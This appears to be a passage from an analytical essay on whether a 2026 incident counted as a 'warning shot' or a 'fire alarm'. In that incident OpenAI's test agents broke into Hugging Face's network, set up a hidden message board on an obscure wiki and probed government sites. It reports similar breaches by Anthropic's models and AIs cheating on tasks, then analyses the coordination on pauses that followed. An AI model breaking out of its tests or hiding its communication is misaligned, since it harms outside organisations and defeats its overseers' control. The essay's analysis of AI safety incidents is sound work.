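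OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot" for itself and for the world. It fits AISafety.info's broad definition of the term but not the EA Forum's, since it was nowhere near a global catastrophe. Kokotajlo's definition requires that it changed the minds of more than half the sceptics, which nobody seems to have measured. On Shah's 2020 severity scale, it probably belongs with the moderate cases, which he compared to crimes. Hubinger's definition is harder to apply, because the harm was real but OpenAI had not released the model mainly responsible for it. OpenAI illustrated how AIs cheat on their tasks with the old boat race that Shah had counted as a minor warning shot.

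### What people took the breach to mean

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety company Apollo Research, told CBS News that the incident was clear evidence that the world doesn't know how to build such systems safely. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, called it a "wake-up call", according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI's rogue AI hack was just the beginning, Hugging Face warns*. But Wolf added that many companies had yet to realise how much the threat had changed, which suggests that the danger was far from common knowledge.

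John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, rejected the alarm. He argued in the Hindustan Times article *'Primarily a PR story'* that OpenAI has been calling its technology dangerous since 2019 to suggest that it is powerful and worth investing in. He accepted that AI models were getting good at finding security flaws, but pointed out that defenders can use the models too.

Others drew a lesson about who should have access to AI. Hugging Face had been unable to use the best models from OpenAI or Anthropic to defend itself and had turned to Chinese ones instead. According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, frustration over this led Nvidia to launch an alliance of more than 40 companies and other organisations to share open security tools. In *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, Willison (2026) likewise thought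 the case showed that unequal access to models was making software harder to secure. People who accept this lesson may want AI companies to give defenders earlier access to more powerful models.

The breach came close to being common knowledge among laboratory heads. One who followed the news in August could be nearly certain that all the others had heard about it, but she could not be certain that they were alarmed, or that alarm would make them want to slow down.

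The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that many people grew far more alarmed as details slowly emerged. Elmore had feared the opposite effect, and in her story about the hospitals, people lose interest while investigators work out what happened. In September a separate group of researchers found another message board, which OpenAI's agents had started in May on an obscure German wiki and filled with roughly 18,000 messages. But Mowshowitz was describing people who already followed the subject closely, and they may be unusual.

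### Other laboratories had the same problem

In the days after OpenAI's admission, Anthropic and Meta revealed that their own models had reached outside networks during internal tests, though CBS News described these incidents as apparently smaller. Anthropic said its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests going back to April, according to the Anadolu Agency's *Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

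These disclosures removed an easy excuse. After the first incident, Carla might think it equally likely that OpenAI was unusually careless or that every laboratory had the same problem. Suppose that any other laboratory has a 10% chance of finding a similar incident in its records if OpenAI was unusually careless, and a 60% chance if the problem is general. If two more laboratories check and both find one, she should be about 97% confident that the problem is general. (She should be less confident if other laboratories checked, found nothing and didn't mention it.)

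Dev would see the same announcements and know that Carla had seen them. Because each company was admitting its own fault, others had little reason to doubt that it believed what it said. Unlike ten sealed letters, the announcements had probably made it close to common knowledge among the leading laboratories by August that their tests could spill into the outside world.

However, each laboratory can make its own tests safer without waiting for anyone. Anthropic brought in METR's researchers to help it understand what had gone wrong, and would have had good reason to do so even if its rivals had done nothing.

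We also don't know whether Anthropic and Meta had been waiting for another company to disclose first. They may have found their incidents only because OpenAI's news made them look. Or they may have found disclosure less embarrassing once a rival had admitted to something worse. In that case, OpenAI made disclosure socially acceptable, as a fire alarm is supposed to make it socially acceptable to leave a building. The dates fit both explanations. Any company whose model has broken into someone else's network also has a more ordinary reason to disclose it, since the network's owner may find out anyway.

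### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's admission, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and that its abilities could then grow too quickly for people to understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow that growth deliberately.

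Some of them signed to help create common knowledge, which is what would make the letter a fire alarm. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that it "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, thought coordination would become possible once people in China, the United States and the various laboratories could see that the others also wanted to slow down. His comment appears in a copy of the launch-day list, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments* (2026). David Clyde of OpenAI was afraid of any future without a negotiated slowdown and saw value in demonstrating broad agreement.

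The list had 1,134 signatories that day, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Among them were Shah, Hubinger, Carlsmith and Irpan, who had disagreed about or puzzled over warning shots years earlier. Signing didn't require a view on those disagreements, so their signatures don't show that they had settled them.

Signers of the letter had to agree on very little. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic signed although he didn't think the pace of progress was dangerous yet. Dylan Moore of OpenAI supported the goal but wanted the United States to keep its edge and not slow down while its competitors advanced. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, praised this, since people could sign if they supported preparing to act, whether or not they thought it was time to act. He also quoted Nate Soares of MIRI, who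 complained that the phrase "address emerging risks" could refer to either agents that break into other companies or machines that replace humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was ambiguous and thought this was deliberate.

The letter therefore made it close to common knowledge that many insiders wanted the option of slowing down, but not that many believed the time had come to use it. Some readers may not even have learned that the request was for an option. CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown in AI development* (2026) describes the signatories as urging the government to slow AI down, whereas Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, correctly says that they wanted tools to do so if it ever became necessary. Readers of different reports could therefore have formed different views of what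 the employees believed.

There is some evidence that people had been waiting for others. Of the 1,134 signatories, 267 (nearly a quarter) were anonymous, perhaps because they feared for their reputations or jobs. More people signed after publication, and Willison later reported a total of 1,324. Some of the extra 190 may have joined because they saw famous colleagues on the list, but others had probably not heard about it earlier.

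The breach was only one of the causes. The letter doesn't mention it, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) traces the demand for government action back to April, when Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model could find serious security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. In June the company called for a way to coordinate a global pause and disclosed that its AI was writing more than 80% of its internal code. Both disclosures were signs of what AI could do rather than accidents, and Yudkowsky had that kind of evidence in mind when he wrote about fire alarms.

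OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, so it was not simply a revolt by worried staff. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had helped to shape its wording. A company might support such a letter because it sincerely wants a way to slow down, or because it wants a say in writing the rules. Asking the government to prepare for a slowdown also requires a company to give up much less than slowing down would.

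### A coordination game or a prisoner's dilemma?

The signatories wrote that each company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Axios called this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does best by carrying on, no matter what the other does. Carla and Dev's game is different because each of them is glad to postpone if the other does.

Changing one payoff turns the first game into the second. When the probability of danger is 0.9, postponing together is worth 8 to each of them. Suppose that if Dev postpones and Carla carries on, she wins his customers and gets 9 instead of 0. She will then carry on even if she is certain that he will postpone. He will reason the same way about her, so no public signal, however clear, can get them to postpone together.

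A law could help. If it fined Carla 2 for breaking a joint pause, she would get only 7 by carrying on while Dev postponed, so she would rather postpone with him. Even then, she would have to be more than 80% sure that he would postpone, because she would still lose 4 if she postponed alone. So they might need both a penalty and common knowledge.

The signatories' description of their situation fits either game, since in both a company suffers if it slows down alone. But they asked for technical and governance tools, presumably including ways to check that others have slowed down. If they had thought they lacked only assurance about one another's intentions, they might have been content with a joint announcement.

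In April, Grace had questioned whether coordination was as hard as people suppose in *An easy coordination problem?* (2026). She pointed out that four of the people apparently caught up in the race were saying that AI posed a huge and imminent risk. If they mean it, postponing together should look very attractive to them, as it does to Carla when the danger is high.

Antitrust law, which is meant to stop competitors from colluding, may also prevent companies from acting on what they know about one another. Two laboratory heads could each know that the other wanted to pause and still be afraid to agree on it. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the threat of antitrust action may deter laboratories from working together even when this would clearly be beneficial. Several signatories mentioned the same obstacle, and by November lawyers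 were offering advice on it in Seul, Kully and Serafino's *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (2026).

### Separate pauses

After the breach, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on the latest models it meant to release. The pause lasted two weeks, and the company kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In the same period, Anthropic halted its external cybersecurity tests and suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

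On 19 August Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, wrote that the leading companies seemed to be "sort of paused". He compared this to a yellow flag in motor racing, when all the drivers must slow down behind a safety car and none may overtake. A yellow flag is a good example of a fire alarm, because every driver can see it, knows that the others can see it and knows what they all have to do. But Siegler admitted the comparison was imperfect, because the companies had no formal agreement to slow down.

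The companies seem to have each paused to fix their own problems. Altman said that the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its training. The company used the time to isolate its test systems better, monitor its agents' reasoning and move staff to safety work. It found that its existing monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, had it been running on these tests. OpenAI therefore had good reason to pause and extend that monitoring to its tests, whatever Anthropic was doing.

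Alaga and Schuett had earlier described a possible joint response in *Coordinated pausing*. If a developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, that developer pauses some of its work and the other developers are told. They then pause related work too, and all of them resume only when certain safety conditions are met. The summer's pauses included the first step and some of the repairs, but no company appears to have paused because it was obliged to follow another, and each decided for itself when to resume.

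OpenAI paused again in late September. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) reports that the pause came hours after the company disclosed what its agents had been doing on US government websites. OpenAI was again responding to its own agents' behaviour, and may also have been responding to politicians, who were unlikely to overlook such an intrusion.

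Anthropic's next delay is harder to explain as a repair. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying the delay was "not due to any safety or security incidents". He said Anthropic had decided to hold itself to a higher standard, and he considered six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

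If this is right, no new accident prompted the delay, and Anthropic didn't wait for anyone else. Its rivals couldn't have counted on the delay either, since the company had dropped its pledge to pause nine months earlier. Anthropic may have expected to lose less by pausing alone than Carla would. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) notes that the company continued its smaller experiments, which would make up for some of the lost time, and that it had raised $81.3 billion in a stock market flotation on 19 November. Anthropic also used the time to make its models harder to steal, which benefits it whatever its rivals do.

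A pause by one company can still influence others by showing that the company means what it says. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wanted the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to "signal seriousness to China" before negotiating an international slowdown. In the terms used here, he hoped to raise China's *q*. A pause that requires sacrifice is better evidence of intentions than a letter, but a six-week pause at one company is a weak signal to a foreign government.

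### Amodei's essay and its replies

Amodei first called for a slowdown on 12 September. Earlier in the year he had written that stronger action would depend on stronger evidence of danger. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) said he had become convinced over the previous few months that companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models. The first of his two reasons was how fast AI had been advancing since roughly that summer. A warning shot is supposed to produce this kind of change of mind, although the evidence he cited here was AI's progress and not an accident.

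Dario Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate their pace and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first proposal without waiting for the other two. Altman agreed that frontier development needed pacing and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, while Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right", according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (2026).

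Altman's promise is the clearest case of one company acting because another had. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that by early December OpenAI had announced it would allow at least some form of embedded evaluators. A promise to match a rival resembles the conditional pledge in the previous section, and this one seems to have had some effect. But admitting evaluators doesn't slow a company down much, so Anthropic risked little by going first. Neither Altman nor Musk is reported to have promised to match a delay in training.

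The replies also have less flattering explanations. OpenAI had been under political pressure since July. MacKenzie's *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident* describes how a coalition of policy and safety groups asked the administration for an independent investigation of the breach. The campaign group Public Citizen had also written to Congress (*Congressional Open Letter 7.29.26*, 2026). Inviting evaluators in would have been a sensible response to that pressure even if Amodei had never written his essay. The business newsletter Stratechery was suspicious of Amodei too, and called his proposal unrealistic and "mostly geared to political control of AI".

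Mark Zuckerberg of Meta didn't join in. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he implied an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary and cited Meta's decision to delay one of its own models. On this view, each company can manage its own safety without coordinating with the others.

One public doubter can make a large difference if a pause is worthwhile only when everyone joins. Suppose Carla has four rivals instead of one and thinks each is 90% likely to postpone, independently of the others. The chance that all four do is about 66%, just short of the 67% she needs when the probability of danger is 0.3. If one of them then announces that he sees no need for a pause, and she lowers her estimate for him to 20%, the chance that all four postpone falls to 15%. The exchange in September was public enough for each company head to learn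 where the others stood, and they didn't agree.

### Trump and the White House accord

The employees had asked the US government for help. By 14 September President Trump had rejected guardrails for AI, saying the only one it needed was a strong and smart president (Axios, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs*, 2026). His statement was also a very public signal to every company that its rivals would probably face no penalty for carrying on, which is bad news if the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma.

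On 29 September Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed an accord on AI safety. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes it as self-policing. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, and nobody can enforce it in court.

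A signing ceremony is a good way to create common knowledge because the signatories all commit in public, in front of each other. This one made it common knowledge that the companies would accept some supervision, largely of a kind they had chosen. But none of the measures specifies when a company should slow down or what it should do if a rival's agents escape. Some companies may have signed only because they expected stricter laws otherwise, and the president, who had just rejected guardrails, could show voters that he was doing something.

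### Alarm in the autumn

Concern kept growing after the accord. On 20 November, *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) said that fears of an impending AI catastrophe were higher than ever. The immediate cause was a report suggesting that AI had dramatically accelerated Anthropic's research. The report made people think that an AI able to train a more powerful successor by itself might arrive soon, perhaps by the following summer.

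Hashim and two colleagues wrote that people in AI policy had once asked quietly, and now asked loudly, whether it was too late to avert disaster. If they were right, a sign of AI's progress had made it more acceptable to voice extreme worry, without anyone getting hurt. That is closer to Yudkowsky's fire alarm than anything that happened in July. But the change was limited to a fairly small circle of people, who didn't agree on what to do. Some had given up on policy, which the three writers considered a mistake. Others were drafting laws. California proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors in laboratories, and a member of Congress released a new version of a federal bill on AI.

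Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei's announcement of 30 November also called for legislation. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei's principles included a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Within hours of the announcement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a statement proposing flexible limits on how far superintelligence could surpass people, but they don't appear to have matched Anthropic's delay.

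A more modest proposal might create more common knowledge. OpenAI published figures showing how well its models had predicted text over time. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that the company also called on others to publish theirs and suggested using the measure to pace development. If every company published honest figures, Carla could see how fast Dev was advancing and would know that he could see the same about her. They would still have to agree on how fast was too fast.

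### What people think others believe

All of this evidence is indirect. The best way to tell a warning shot from a fire alarm would be to ask people what they believe about AI risk and what they think others believe. No survey published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked the public or AI company staff both questions before and after any of these incidents.

A simple survey could distinguish a warning shot from a fire alarm. Suppose 1,000 employees say whether they would support a joint pause and guess what percentage of their colleagues would. At first 60% support one, but the average guess is 25%. If an incident raises support to 75% and leaves the average guess at 25%, it was a warning shot and not a fire alarm. If support stays at 60% and the average guess rises to 60%, the incident has shown supporters that they are in the majority, as a fire alarm would. Strictly, the survey should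 also ask employees what they think their colleagues would guess, because people can know they are in the majority and still think that nobody else knows it.

Without such a survey, the evidence is limited to a few remarks. After the July letter, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said he was glad that this was "consensus across labs". Mowshowitz thought the letter was strong evidence that support for avoiding disaster was greater than people had realised. Kokotajlo published new odds for several possible futures and became substantially more hopeful that people would choose wisely, largely because of the letter. All three described what they had learned about other people, whereas the letter contained almost no new evidence about AI. Their remarks are the best sign that anything in 2026 worked even partly like a fire alarm, but all three were already worried.

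The number of signatures doesn't reliably show how many employees agreed with the letter. Mowshowitz quoted a count that put the signatories at about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn. The rest may have disagreed, worried about their jobs or never seen the letter, and their colleagues had no way of knowing which.
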